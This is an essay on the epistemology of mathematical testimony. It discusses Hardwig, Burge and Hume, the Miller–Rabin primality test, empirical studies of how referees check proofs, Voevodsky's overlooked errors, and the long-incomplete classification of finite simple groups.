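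In this example, knowledge seems to require a report that traces back to a sound proof, whether or not the speaker believes it. That would explain the difference between someone who read about Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993 and someone who reads about it today. Both believe a true statement because journalists passed on what experts had told them. But the experts in 1993 were vouching for an argument with a faulty step, so the 1993 reader's belief was true partly by luck, as was the belief of those who accepted Goldston and Yıldırım's first proof.

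### Hardwig on depending on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) explains how the person at the end of such a chain can have good reasons for her belief. He starts from the fact that he believes far more than he could ever gather evidence for. For example, he believes that relativity is correct, but after a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" he suspects he could never follow the evidence. He argues that one person, B, can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to think that another person, A, has good reasons to believe it. B need not understand A's reasons.

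In the Fermat case, the reader can know that a leading journal published the proof, that number theorists have built on it for thirty years, and that nobody with the relevant training disputes it. Hardwig concedes that such reasons are odd, because they do not strengthen the case for the theorem itself, which was just as strong before the reader heard about it. The chain of testimony also has to end with somebody who has the evidence. *A Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* similarly argues that relying only on testimony about proofs is often fine, but that some people's beliefs must rest on mathematical arguments.

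Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. If an amateur reads Wiles's paper and finds a step that looks wrong, she should usually conclude that she has misunderstood it. She may raise the objection, but only people with the right training can judge whether it is sound. Hardwig allows exceptions when she has reason to think that the experts are biased, lying or protecting colleagues. He also grants that his advice gives her no answer when the experts disagree.

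So far this shows only that her belief is reasonable. To argue that it can also be knowledge, Hardwig turns to a physics paper with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the group knows the result and no individual does. He leaves the choice open, but suggests that philosophers may find group knowledge easier to accept, because it keeps the link between knowing something and having evidence for it.

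On the group view, the reader could say "we know Fermat's Last Theorem" but not "I know it". This avoids the claim that nobody knows the theorem. But it still implies that individual mathematicians don't know most of what they use and teach, which was the main objection to the sceptic's view. Vicarious knowledge therefore looks like the better option.

### The checking of de Branges's proof

Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991 in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge*, where one of his examples was Louis de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach considered functions of a complex variable of the form

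f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

which are defined inside the unit circle and never take the same value twice there. He conjectured that the size of the coefficient aₙ is never more than n. Bieberbach proved this for a₂, and over the next decades other mathematicians got as far as a₆, according to Purdue University's *Purdue Professor Solves 68-Year-Old Math Problem*. In 1984 de Branges, a professor at Purdue, announced a proof for every coefficient.

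Mathematicians did not at first believe de Branges's proof of the Bieberbach conjecture, because he had already announced several incorrect results. According to ThatsMaths' *De Branges’s Proof of the Bieberbach Conjecture* (2021), a team of mathematicians at the Steklov Institute in Leningrad, where he was on leave, went through the proof, filled in a few gaps and accepted it. De Branges's 16-page paper, *A proof of the Bieberbach conjecture* (1985), thanks the Leningrad seminar for confirming the result. FitzGerald and Pommerenke published a simplified version of the proof in *The de Branges theorem on univalent functions* (1985).

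De Branges had relied on other people too. Walter Gautschi, a computer scientist at Purdue, helped him with numerical checks. Richard Askey recognized an inequality the proof needed as one he and George Gasper had published in 1976.

Someone who heard about the proof only from de Branges, early in 1984, had only a weak reason to believe the conjecture. Hearing about it from the Leningrad team was a much better reason, although the central argument was the same. Hardwig concluded in 1991 that scientists have "no alternative to trust", including trust in each other's character. By this he means that they need their colleagues to be truthful, competent and careful, and usually cannot check whether they are. The Leningrad mathematicians did not have to trust de Branges in this way, because they could test his argument. But everyone who relied on their verdict had to trust that they had checked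 the proof and reported their findings honestly.

An author's record also affects whether anyone reads a proof. In 2004 de Branges put a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis online. *The strange case of Louis de Branges*, in the London Review of Books, reported no evidence that any mathematician had read it, even though his earlier proof of the Bieberbach conjecture had been correct. Since no qualified reader had vouched for the new proof, a member of the public had no good reason to believe it.

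Hardwig defended the principle that if A knows that B knows something, then A knows it too. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, replies that this is true but has little to do with trust, because whatever B knows is true and A can simply infer it. Trust matters when A cannot establish that B has good reasons, and Kappel thinks members of large research projects are usually in this position. He proposes that trust is a disposition to believe a source without first working out whether it is reliable. Trust can give knowledge if the person is selective about sources and would stop believing when warning signs appear.

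By this test, only some people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem know it. A person who believes every headline about a solved problem would also have believed in 1988 that Yoichi Miyaoka had proved the theorem. She is not selective, so her belief that Wiles proved it is true but may not be knowledge.

### Burge on the right to believe what one is told

Hardwig's reader has reasons to trust number theorists, but philosophers disagree about whether she needs them. Geist and colleagues describe two camps. Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer must have positive reasons for thinking a report is reliable, drawn from other sources such as perception and memory. Anti-reductionists treat testimony as a basic source of knowledge, like perception or memory, which a person may rely on unless something counts against it.

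Tyler Burge gave an influential defence of the second position in *Content Preservation* (1993). He argued that a person is entitled to accept a statement that someone presents as true, if she understands it and has no stronger reason to reject it. An entitlement, in his sense, is a right to believe something even if she cannot give reasons for it. His reason is that statements that make sense normally come from rational sources, which normally present truths. On this view, a child who hears about Fermat's Last Theorem from a teacher can know it is true without knowing anything about journals or referees.

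An obvious objection is that rational people sometimes lie and often make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* asks why a hearer should then take a speaker's word at all. Elizabeth Fricker argued that accepting testimony by default is gullible, and that hearers have to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. Burge could answer that the entitlement lapses once there is a reason for doubt. People who announce that they have proved a famous conjecture are usually wrong, like the 621 who entered the Fermat competition in its first year, and anyone who knows this has a reason to doubt the next such claim. The statement that number theorists have accepted a proof for decades is right far more often, so Burge's principle gives much more support to today's reader than to someone who has just received an amateur's manuscript.

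Burge also held that knowledge from testimony can be a priori. Critics such as Anna-Sara Malmgren reply that such knowledge is not a priori, because the hearer's belief rests partly on the experience of what the speaker said. The same dispute arises over proofs that use computer calculations. Whichever side is right, the reader can still know the theorem, because plenty of knowledge is not a priori.

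### The comparison with memory

Burge supported his view by comparing testimony with memory. Nobody can hold all the steps of a long proof in mind at once. A mathematician reading page 100 of Wiles's paper uses a lemma from page 20 because she remembers checking it, even if she has forgotten the argument. If she could know a theorem only while holding its whole proof in mind, she could know Euclid's theorem about primes but hardly any theorem with a long proof.

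Her memory could be described as giving her an extra premise: "I checked the lemma, and my memory is usually right." Her knowledge of the theorem would then depend partly on a fact about herself, much as the hearer's depends on facts about number theorists. Burge rejected this description. He held that memory preserves a result, along with whatever support it originally had, without adding a premise, and he thought testimony can do the same between people.

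Memory differs from testimony in some ways. A person's memory can fail her, but only another person could have a motive to deceive her, and she did once follow the lemma. The sceptic can therefore revise the requirement, so that a person knows a theorem only if she has grasped a proof of it at some time. But suppose a retired mathematician checked Wiles's proof in 1996 and has since forgotten all of it, and a colleague believes the theorem because she told him. The revised requirement implies that she knows the theorem and he doesn't. Yet both beliefs come from the same careful reading, and neither of them could now reconstruct a single step. If all she has left is her own note that reads "checked", she is also relying on a written report.

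### Hume on the fallible reader

Hume argued in *Of scepticism with regard to reason* that even a person who follows a proof has only a probability that it is correct, whereas the sceptic might say that she is certain and that only a person who hears about the proof is left with a probability. The rules of mathematics are certain, Hume wrote, but people make mistakes in applying them, so a mathematician has to consider how often her reasoning has misled her before. He therefore thought that other people's approval properly adds to her confidence. He compared her to merchants, who set out their accounts in a way that helps to catch mistakes instead of relying only on the accountant's skill.

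Small risks add up over a long argument. Suppose a reader judges each step correctly 9,999 times out of 10,000, and her mistakes are independent. Over 10,000 steps, the chance that she makes no mistake is only about 37%. Not every mistake would hide a real error, but she has good reason to want others to check the proof too. *The role of testimony in mathematics* (Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen, 2020) makes the related point that each additional expert makes a serious error less likely, because experts check proofs in different ways.

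A person can therefore reasonably be surer of a theorem they have only heard about than of one they have proved themselves. Pelc imagines being offered a $10,000 bet on various theorems, which he loses if anyone shows within a year that the statement is false. He would refuse to bet on a result he had just proved and submitted to a journal. He would bet without hesitation on the Riemann mapping theorem, whose proof he has never seen, because many people have checked and used it for a long time. The terms of the bet exaggerate the contrast a little, since he would lose on his own theorem even if he had only left out a minor assumption.

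Hume took the argument further. Each judgment about one's own reliability could also be mistaken, so it needs another judgment to correct it, and so on without end. He claimed that each correction takes away some confidence until none is left. This doesn't follow, because if the corrections take away 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001 and so on, a confidence of 1 never falls below 0.888…. Doubting an estimate also need not lower it, because the estimate might have been too low. Hume admitted that nobody could live by his argument, and Millican (2025), in *Oxford Lectures on David Hume, 2024-25*, points out that it disappears from Hume's later work, perhaps because he realized that it fails. The more modest point about fallible readers does not depend on this argument.

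### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Someone who has followed Wiles's proof still clearly differs from someone who has only heard about it. Longworth suggests that the difference may be in understanding or mathematical ability, for example, rather than in knowledge of the theorem. Someone who has only heard about the proof may therefore lack something important, as the sceptic says, but still know the theorem.

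Testimony can pass on some understanding. A reader who learns that a solution would produce an elliptic curve that cannot be modular, and that Wiles proved all such curves modular, knows roughly why there are no solutions. But she probably cannot answer a new question about the argument, such as why it does not also rule out solutions when the exponent is 2, like 3² + 4² = 5².

The Frey curve for this solution is the earlier example of a modular curve, y² = x(x + 9)(x − 16), whose level is 15. Ribet's theorem, which would lower the level to 2 for larger prime exponents, applies only if the relevant pattern of symmetries is not too simple. For exponent 2, the pattern concerns the points of the curve where y = 0. These are at x = 0, −9 and 16, all whole numbers, so the symmetries of the algebraic numbers do not move them. The pattern is therefore as simple as possible, and Ribet's theorem does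 not apply to this curve.

A reader of this explanation now knows, largely from testimony, one reason the proof does not apply to squares. A number theorist could have worked it out without help and could also say what happens with a different equation. That ability takes practice and can't be acquired just by believing what others say. This is probably why mathematicians keep studying proofs of theorems they have believed for years.

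### Transferability and the Miller–Rabin test

The sceptic assumed that only a grasp of a proof gives knowledge in mathematics. There is a way to test this without involving testimony, by looking at very strong evidence that mathematicians do not count as proof. The Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller and Michael Rabin developed in the 1970s, checks whether a large odd number n is prime. Each round works as follows:

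1. Choose a whole number a, called the base, at random from 1 to n − 1.
2. Halve n − 1 until an odd number d is left.
3. Find the remainder when n divides aᵈ. If it is 1 or n − 1, then n passes the round.
4. Otherwise keep squaring the remainder and reducing it again, until the exponent reaches (n − 1)/2. If n − 1 appears, n passes. If it never does, n is composite, meaning that it is not prime.

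A prime number always passes. If n is prime, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves the remainder 1 when divided by n, by Fermat's little theorem, and the only remainders whose squares leave 1 are 1 and n − 1. So a number that fails even one round must be composite.

A composite number can pass a round by luck. For 91, which is 7 × 13, n − 1 is 90 and d is 45. With base 2 the remainder is 57, so 91 fails, which shows that it is composite. With base 9 the remainder is 1, so 91 passes. It passes with 18 of the 90 possible bases. Rabin proved that any odd composite number passes with at most a quarter of the possible bases, so its chance of passing fifty rounds with random bases is at most 4⁻⁵⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹.

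The chance that a number is composite once it has passed differs from this figure, because it also depends on how common primes are. Only about one in 2,300 numbers with 1,000 digits is prime. Even so, if a randomly chosen number of that size passes fifty rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 2 in 10²⁷.

Mathematicians still do not count fifty successful rounds as a proof that a number is prime. Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997) that they have no good epistemic reason for this, meaning none connected with finding out the truth. Mathematicians accept long published proofs even though the chance of an undetected error in one is far greater than 2 in 10²⁷. According to Geist and colleagues, Fallis later pointed out that mathematicians also sometimes find it acceptable for an author to leave steps that he has never tried to check directly.

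Kenny Easwaran replied in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) that a proof, unlike a record of test results, is transferable, so a qualified reader needs nothing beyond the text. Suppose someone publishes the fifty bases she used and the result of each round. A reader can redo every calculation, but the results support the conclusion only if she chose the bases at random. The reader can't tell from the text whether she did, and has to trust that she didn't pick bases she knew would pass, as someone could do with 91.

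A proof's validity does not depend on how its author found it. For example, we can prove that 11 is prime by noting that 2¹⁰ leaves the remainder 1 on division by 11, while 2⁵ leaves 10 and 2² leaves 4. These remainders are sufficient by a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas, because 2 and 5 are the only primes that divide 10. The argument would be just as good if the author had chosen the base 2 because of a dream.

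Defenders of Fallis have several replies. A reader who distrusts the author can choose fifty new bases and run the test herself in moments. This gives her excellent evidence, but it comes from her own experiment rather than the published text, and the next reader will have to repeat the exercise. It is also unclear whether many modern proofs are transferable in practice, since few people can follow them and those few rely on literature they haven't read. And transferability does not make a given person's belief any more likely to be true. It mainly benefits the community, because any qualified reader can find a mistake without knowing whether the author was honest or careful.

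This seems a good enough reason for journals to insist on proofs, but it doesn't show that a person who runs fifty rounds of the test on a 1,000-digit number, and gets the right answer, fails to know that the number is prime. Software that generates encryption keys relies on such tests. If she does know, then a person can know a mathematical fact without grasping a proof of it, and the sceptic's first premise is false. A report that experts have checked Wiles's proof isn't transferable either, and its strength as evidence depends on who the experts were and how carefully they read.

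## How referees and other mathematicians check proofs

Until recently, hardly anyone had studied how carefully experts read proofs. When Geist and colleagues wrote about refereeing in 2010, they knew of no study of it in mathematics, although researchers had studied it extensively at medical journals. Later studies are mostly small and rely heavily on mathematicians' reports of their own habits, but they agree that referees rarely verify every line.

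Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024) is the largest of these studies. He interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who worked for publishers, and collected 100 referee reports on whether papers were correct. About 70% of the journals that came up were in the top two tiers of an Australian ranking, so the study mainly describes refereeing at higher-ranked journals.

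### What editors expect

Editors disagree about how much a referee should check. Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors in March 2009 and received 13 replies. Of the eleven who answered this question, six thought the referee should check all proofs in detail and five thought checking some was enough. One of the six added that, to be reasonable, he was happy when a referee checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% for top journals and 42.5% for middling ones, but with only about four editors in each group, this difference is not reliable.

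The editors in Greiffenhagen's study typically spent eight to ten hours refereeing a paper. Some had spent 50 hours, and one remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Because refereeing takes so much work, most mathematics journals ask only one referee to check a paper. The most selective journals often split the job between a senior mathematician, who gives a quick opinion on whether the result is important, and a less famous, often younger one, who then goes through the proofs. Only exceptional papers, like those of Wiles and Hales, get a team of referees.

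One editor said that the author bears 100% of the responsibility for mistakes and the referee 85%. Under American Mathematical Society guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced" that the paper is accurate, so reports vary. Some referees certify that everything is correct, some write that they found no mistakes, and some admit that they did not check everything. Reports are confidential, so readers of the published paper cannot tell which kind the editor received.

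### How referees read a paper

Many of the people Greiffenhagen interviewed said that, instead of reading a proof line by line, they first work out its main idea and then look for the places where it could fail. On a well-known problem, experts usually know which obstacle stopped earlier attempts, because they have often tried it themselves. One interviewee said he opens a 70-page paper at page 37 because he already knows the difficulty has to be there. If the author gets past the obstacle without a new idea, the proof is probably wrong.

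Referees also slow down when something looks suspicious. A lemma may seem too strong for the methods used to prove it, or may not fit what the referee knows from other papers. A careful author may suddenly become vague. Referees check steps that look standard much less closely. One referee of a 34-page paper read the first part closely, found it excellent, and "simply believed" the rest.

Line Edslev Andersen, a philosopher of mathematics, found much the same in interviews with seven mathematicians. According to Greiffenhagen's summary, they compared a paper's results with what they already knew and mostly checked in detail only what surprised them. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 54 mathematicians and found more variety, as some checked every detail and others trusted certain authors.

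Referees usually know who wrote a paper, and they check a recent PhD's work more strictly than that of someone whose papers have held up for decades. They trust even a famous author less outside his own specialty. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) asked nine mathematicians to judge arguments that supposedly came from either colleagues or students. The mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on who they thought had written them.

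This is a sensible way to use scarce time, since a good track record is evidence that a proof works. But it makes mistakes hardest to find when a trusted author uses a familiar method.

### What mathematicians do with a single step

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, looked at checking step by step. He asked eight research-active mathematicians at a regional American university to think aloud while judging short arguments in number theory, which was not the research field of any of them. Between them they considered 225 steps:

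| What the mathematician did | Steps |
|---|---|
| Accepted the step at once, without comment | 122 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |
| Accepted it after working out a proof | 15 |
| Accepted it after an informal argument | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |

One step was the claim that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 if a is even. One mathematician tried a = 2, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true because 3ᵃ is a power of 9 when a is even, and every power of 9 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8. A single example does not show this, though it might reassure someone who already expected the claim to hold.

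Several of these mathematicians said they first read a proof quickly to get the big picture. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tested this by recording the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line about halfway through their reading time, much later than they would have if they had skimmed the proof first. They moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more than the students did, as if working out why one followed from the other.

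The proofs were short, and people may well read a 50-page paper differently. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about the interview studies, because mathematicians do not always read the way they say they do. The referees' admissions that they skip steps are more credible, since some admit the same thing in their reports to editors, where it does not make them look good.

### Which gaps are acceptable, and to whom

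Every informal proof leaves steps out, so a referee has to decide which omissions matter. Don Fallis distinguished three kinds of gap, which Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, summarize:

- **Enthymematic gap:** the author has worked out the missing steps but leaves them out to save space or make the proof easier to read.
- **Untraversed gap:** the author has never checked directly that the step follows.
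- **Inferential gap:** the argument the author has in mind is not a proof at all.

Different kinds of gaps in a proof can look identical on the page. A phrase like "it is easy to see that" could cover any of them, and the referee can usually tell which kind it is only by trying to fill the gap or asking the author. Fallis argued that some accepted proofs contain gaps that nobody in the community has filled, though he admitted that undeniable examples are hard to find.

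Whether a gap is acceptable also depends on who wrote the proof and for whom. One argument in Weber's study, supposedly by a student, tried to prove that if 3 divides n² then 3 divides n. It went directly from n·n = 3x, for some whole number x, to the conclusion that 3 divides n. This is correct, but only because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The same step fails with 4 in place of 3, since 2·2 = 4·1 but 4 does not divide 2.

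All eight mathematicians noticed the missing theorem. Five judged the proof invalid, but with reservations, because they did not know whether the student was allowed to assume the theorem. Nobody would expect the author of a research paper to mention it, because expert readers can supply the reason themselves, but this exercise tested whether a student could justify the step.

According to Greiffenhagen, referees rarely report real mistakes. Far more often they get stuck and ask for more detail. Authors can usually provide it, but sometimes filling one gap opens another, and occasionally the author withdraws the paper. Sometimes the author stays convinced and the referee does not, although the referee cannot point to an error. One editor could not understand why nobody would give an opinion on a certain paper until he asked a specialist at a party, who told him that people in the field doubted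 the result but had not yet found a mistake.

In practice, journals put the burden on the author. Geist and colleagues describe rejection as the default, so the referee has to give reasons for accepting a paper. This seems right for a journal, but it means a rejection doesn't show that the proof is wrong.

### How often mathematicians disagree

Mathematicians usually agree that a proof is invalid when it contains a clear mistake, but they can disagree about other proofs, even though philosophers and textbook authors have often claimed that they nearly always agree. The mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study reliably rejected three arguments with obvious errors, but split six to six on an argument about the number e. One complained that the author had not said how he defined the exponential and the logarithm, so it was unclear which of their properties the proof could use. Another thought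 the proof was probably valid but hid a lot of assumptions.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) repeated the test with 109 mathematicians and one purported proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians again disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. The researchers then gave those who had accepted it a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it, but most did not change their minds. If they had only overlooked a problem, pointing it out should have persuaded them, so the mathematicians seem to have had different standards for what a proof may leave out.

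Mathematicians agree almost completely about more typical proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report a study in which Weber and Jennifer Czocher showed five arguments to nearly 100 mathematicians. More than 98% agreed on three of them, accepting two textbook-style proofs and rejecting an argument that relied only on examples. They divided over the two unusual ones, with 62% accepting a proof that used a computer and 39% accepting a proof that was a picture.

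The experiments suggest that mathematicians agree about errors once they see them, and disagree mainly about missing detail and unfamiliar methods. But all the arguments were short, and it would be hard to repeat the experiments with research papers. One of Greiffenhagen's editors thought that in some cases maybe five people in the world could read all the details.

Some indirect evidence about research papers comes from Geist and colleagues, who compared how often referees of the same paper agreed, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A mathematics conference scored 0.78, and seven conferences in theoretical computer science, whose results are also theorems, scored between 0.20 and 0.56. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. However, these figures include only one mathematics conference, and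 they measure agreement about whether to accept a paper, which also depends on how interesting the paper is.

### Why several checkers are better than one

Many mathematicians will not use a theorem in their own work unless they have checked the proof themselves or several experts have. Andersen and colleagues attribute the benefit of extra checkers to differences in what experts know and how they prefer to work. One expert might recalculate an estimate that another accepts without checking, while the second might test the theorem on an example the first doesn't know.

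Extra checkers can make it less likely that an error goes unnoticed. To use invented numbers, suppose that 100 of every 1,000 submitted proofs are seriously wrong, that each checker misses an error 30% of the time, that the checkers' misses are independent, and that nobody objects to a correct proof. After one checker, an average of 30 wrong proofs remain along with the 900 correct ones, so a proof that passes has a 30/930, or about 3.2%, chance of being wrong. After three checkers, an average of 2.7 wrong proofs remain, and the chance falls to about 0.3%.

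Suppose instead that ten of the 100 wrong proofs contain a kind of error that every expert misses. More checkers would gradually catch the errors in the other 90, but not in these ten.

| Checkers who found no error | Chance of a serious error if misses are independent | Chance if every expert misses a tenth of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
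| 10 | less than 0.001% | 1.1% |

In the last column, the chance of an error never falls below 10/910, or about 1.1%, however many experts read the proof. After three checkers, about 80% of the remaining risk comes from errors that no further expert of the same kind would find. Someone with a different background, or a different method of checking, would then help more than a fourth specialist.

Most journals use one referee, so other checks have to come from elsewhere. Andersen (2021), in *The Social Epistemology of Mathematical Proof*, writes that the community accepts a proof only once a number of experts have checked it. Some check it before publication, as colleagues or in seminars. Others find mistakes years later, typically when they try to use the result or prove it in another way. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study thought that the author is most often the one who finds an error.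 One editor had withdrawn his own paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae* after he found, in the page proofs, a serious mistake that the referee had missed. Someone else proved the theorem two years later.

But people who use a theorem do not necessarily check its proof. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine research mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), and one said of a published proof's correctness, "If it is in a journal, I assume it is." Dreher and Heinze (2018) describe a survey of 40 German mathematicians in which the average respondent reported frequently accepting a theorem if its proof had been in print for a long time and nothing had contradicted it.

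Using a theorem tests it to some extent. The false lemma of 2003 was discovered because it led to a result about primes that was too strong to be true. But this works only when the statement itself is false. If a true theorem has a faulty proof, people can use it for decades without deriving anything false from it, so a long record of use is better evidence for the theorem than for its proof.

### Errors that every reader missed

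Vladimir Voevodsky described such a case from his own work in a 2014 essay, *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations*. In 1992–93 he wrote a paper that became part of the basis of motivic cohomology, a theory in algebraic geometry. Several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their research, but none noticed that the proof of a key lemma was wrong. Voevodsky discovered this only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the subject in Princeton and Pierre Deligne, another Fields Medal winner, took notes and checked every step. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but Voevodsky proved a weaker one that was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

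Voevodsky's explanation was that mathematicians hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to check, looks like arguments they know to be correct, and comes from an author they trust. Referees say they skip steps under much the same conditions. The readers of Voevodsky's paper probably all had similar reasons for skipping the same lemma, so having many readers gave much less protection against error than it seemed to.

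Voevodsky's other example took longer to resolve. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about homotopy types, which classify shapes up to continuous deformation. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that their main result could not be true, but he did not identify the mistake in their proof, so the error could have been in his argument or theirs. Voevodsky and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. Other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged its authors, who by then had strong reputations. Voevodsky went on believing it until the autumn of 2013. He became a leading advocate of proof assistants, largely because of these experiences.

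Since about 2019, Kevin Buzzard has argued in talks that number theorists depend on a small group of senior figures, the "elders", to know which published results are reliable. He says a newcomer cannot get this information from the journals and has to ask. He worries that the elders might be wrong, or might retire without writing down what they know. One of his examples was a 2013 monograph by James Arthur that many papers depend on, although it relied on papers that Arthur had announced but not published. In a passage that Frans and Kosolosky quote, the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote more harshly that "we rely on the judgment of the bosses in the field" when a proof is too long for anyone to fill in the details.

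Relying on senior mathematicians helps because they often know about doubtful papers that nobody has publicly corrected. But it makes independent checks hard to count. If ten mathematicians accept a proof because the same respected colleague told them it was fine, perhaps only one person has checked it.

### How many published proofs are wrong

Nobody knows how many published proofs are wrong. The most frequently quoted figure comes from a 1972 article by Philip Davis, who wrote that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* told him, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Frans and Kosolosky cite the article for the claim that half of published proofs contain errors, without mentioning the jest. Even if the figure were accurate, a flaw could be a misprint or a missing assumption. Frans and Kosolosky see no reason to think that most published results are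 false.

In 1935 Maurice Lecat listed 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Such a list shows that mistakes get into print, but not how often, because it leaves out the papers without errors and the errors nobody has found. Greiffenhagen's editors mostly believed that serious mistakes are rare. Their evidence is better for important papers, which many people read closely, than for papers that hardly anyone has opened since publication.

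Published corrections don't reliably show how often mathematicians make mistakes either. Joseph Grcar found in 2013 that mathematics journals print considerably fewer corrections than journals in other fields. Mathematicians may make fewer mistakes, but Frans and Kosolosky point to other explanations. Few mathematics journals have policies that invite corrections, and some privately advise authors to post them on their own websites. Theodore Hill found several counterexamples to claims in a 2006 article. The journal printed a correction that he considered inadequate, and more than two years later he was still trying to get his counterexamples published.

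To measure the error rate, someone would have to check every proof in a random sample of published papers. Refereeing the papers again in the ordinary way would miss the same kinds of error. Formalizing them would be strict enough, but until 2026 that took far too much work for a large sample.

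## The classification of finite simple groups: a proof spread over hundreds of papers

Probably nobody has ever read the whole original proof of the classification of finite simple groups. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the AI company Axiom Math's account of its own work on the theorem, puts the proof at roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Other estimates range from 10,000 to nearly 20,000 pages, presumably because people disagree about which papers belong to the proof.

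### What the theorem says

A group is a collection of transformations in which doing one after another always gives a transformation in the same collection, and each can be undone by one in the collection. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group. There are 24 because any of the six faces can end up on top, in any of four orientations.

Many finite groups break down into smaller ones, roughly as whole numbers factor into primes. Mathematicians break them down using normal subgroups, which are a special kind of group inside them. A simple group's only normal subgroups are itself and the one that contains only the "do nothing" transformation, so it does not break down further.

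The comparison with primes is imperfect because the same simple groups can combine to form different groups. The primes 2 and 3 multiply to give only 6, but the simple groups with 2 and 3 elements can form either the group of six rotations of a regular hexagon or the group of six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, including reflections. Solomon mentions in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, a 2018 progress report, that there are billions of groups with 1,024 elements. Each is built from ten copies of the same two-element group.

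The theorem states that every finite simple group is one of the following:

- a cyclic group of prime order, like the five rotations of a regular pentagon;
- an alternating group, which contains half of the ways to rearrange five or more objects (those that take an even number of swaps);
- a group of Lie type, from one of sixteen infinite families that mathematicians construct over finite number systems, often out of matrices;
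- one of 26 "sporadic" groups that fit into no family. The smallest has 7,920 elements, and the largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³.

Most of the difficulty is in showing that the list is complete. Mathematicians assume that it is incomplete and take a smallest simple group that is not on it. Any simple group that occurs inside this one is smaller, so it is on the list. They use this to show, case by case, that the group they started with is on the list after all.

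Solomon describes four main cases, in which groups are "odd" or "even" and "small" or "large", depending roughly on which matrix groups they resemble. The small even groups are called quasithin. The proof needs all four cases. If an unlisted quasithin group existed, larger groups might contain it. The arguments in the other three cases would not apply to those larger groups, because they assume that everything inside a group is already on the list.

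### Declared finished, with one case unwritten

In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved, in 255 pages, that every finite simple group other than the cyclic ones has an even number of elements. This gave the project a workable starting point. By 1978 Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up a 16-step plan for the rest, was ready to tell the International Congress of Mathematicians that the proof was nearly complete. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, Gorenstein (1978) admitted that one does not normally announce theorems as "almost proved". He expected the proof to fill at least 5,000 journal pages, of which perhaps 80% existed in print or as preprints.

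It is hard to say when the proof was supposed to be complete. In *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Michael Aschbacher dated it to "sometime during the summer of 1980". Although he was one of the main contributors, he could say only that, as far as he could reconstruct events, Ronald Solomon had supplied the last piece. At least another thousand pages had yet to be published. Gorenstein announced the classification in 1983.

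The quasithin case was one piece that never appeared. Geoffrey Mason had announced around 1980 that he had classified these groups, and had written a manuscript of about 800 pages, but he didn't publish it. A few people received copies, one section at a time, and it took years for anyone to realize that the manuscript was incomplete. Aschbacher wrote a continuation that assumed the results Mason said he had proved. Aschbacher had read the manuscript only superficially, but even the part it covered seemed to lack some lemmas. He thought Mason could turn it into a proof with enough work, but Mason had moved on to another subject and wasn't interested.

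Gorenstein seems to have been misinformed about the quasithin case when he made his announcement, according to doc.surf's *classification of finite simple groups*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. Specialists later knew the true state of the case. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre recalled in a 2003 interview that he had argued with group theorists about it for years. They told him that it was not a gap, only something nobody had written up yet, but he could not see the difference.

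Serre seems to have been right. Experts do leave out steps they know how to fill in, but nobody had filled in this one, and doing so later took a two-volume book. Mathematicians in other fields were in a worse position than Serre, because most of them had no reason to ask. Any paper they looked up had passed its referees, but experts had not checked a complete proof of the theorem.

### What rested on the theorem in the meantime

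Mathematicians started using the classification at once. They usually reduce a question about all finite groups to a question about simple ones, then go through the list. Schreier's conjecture, for example, concerns the symmetries of a simple group that do not come from the group's own elements. It states that the building blocks of these extra symmetries are all cyclic. The known proof checks this for each family and each sporadic group, so it would miss any simple group not on the list.

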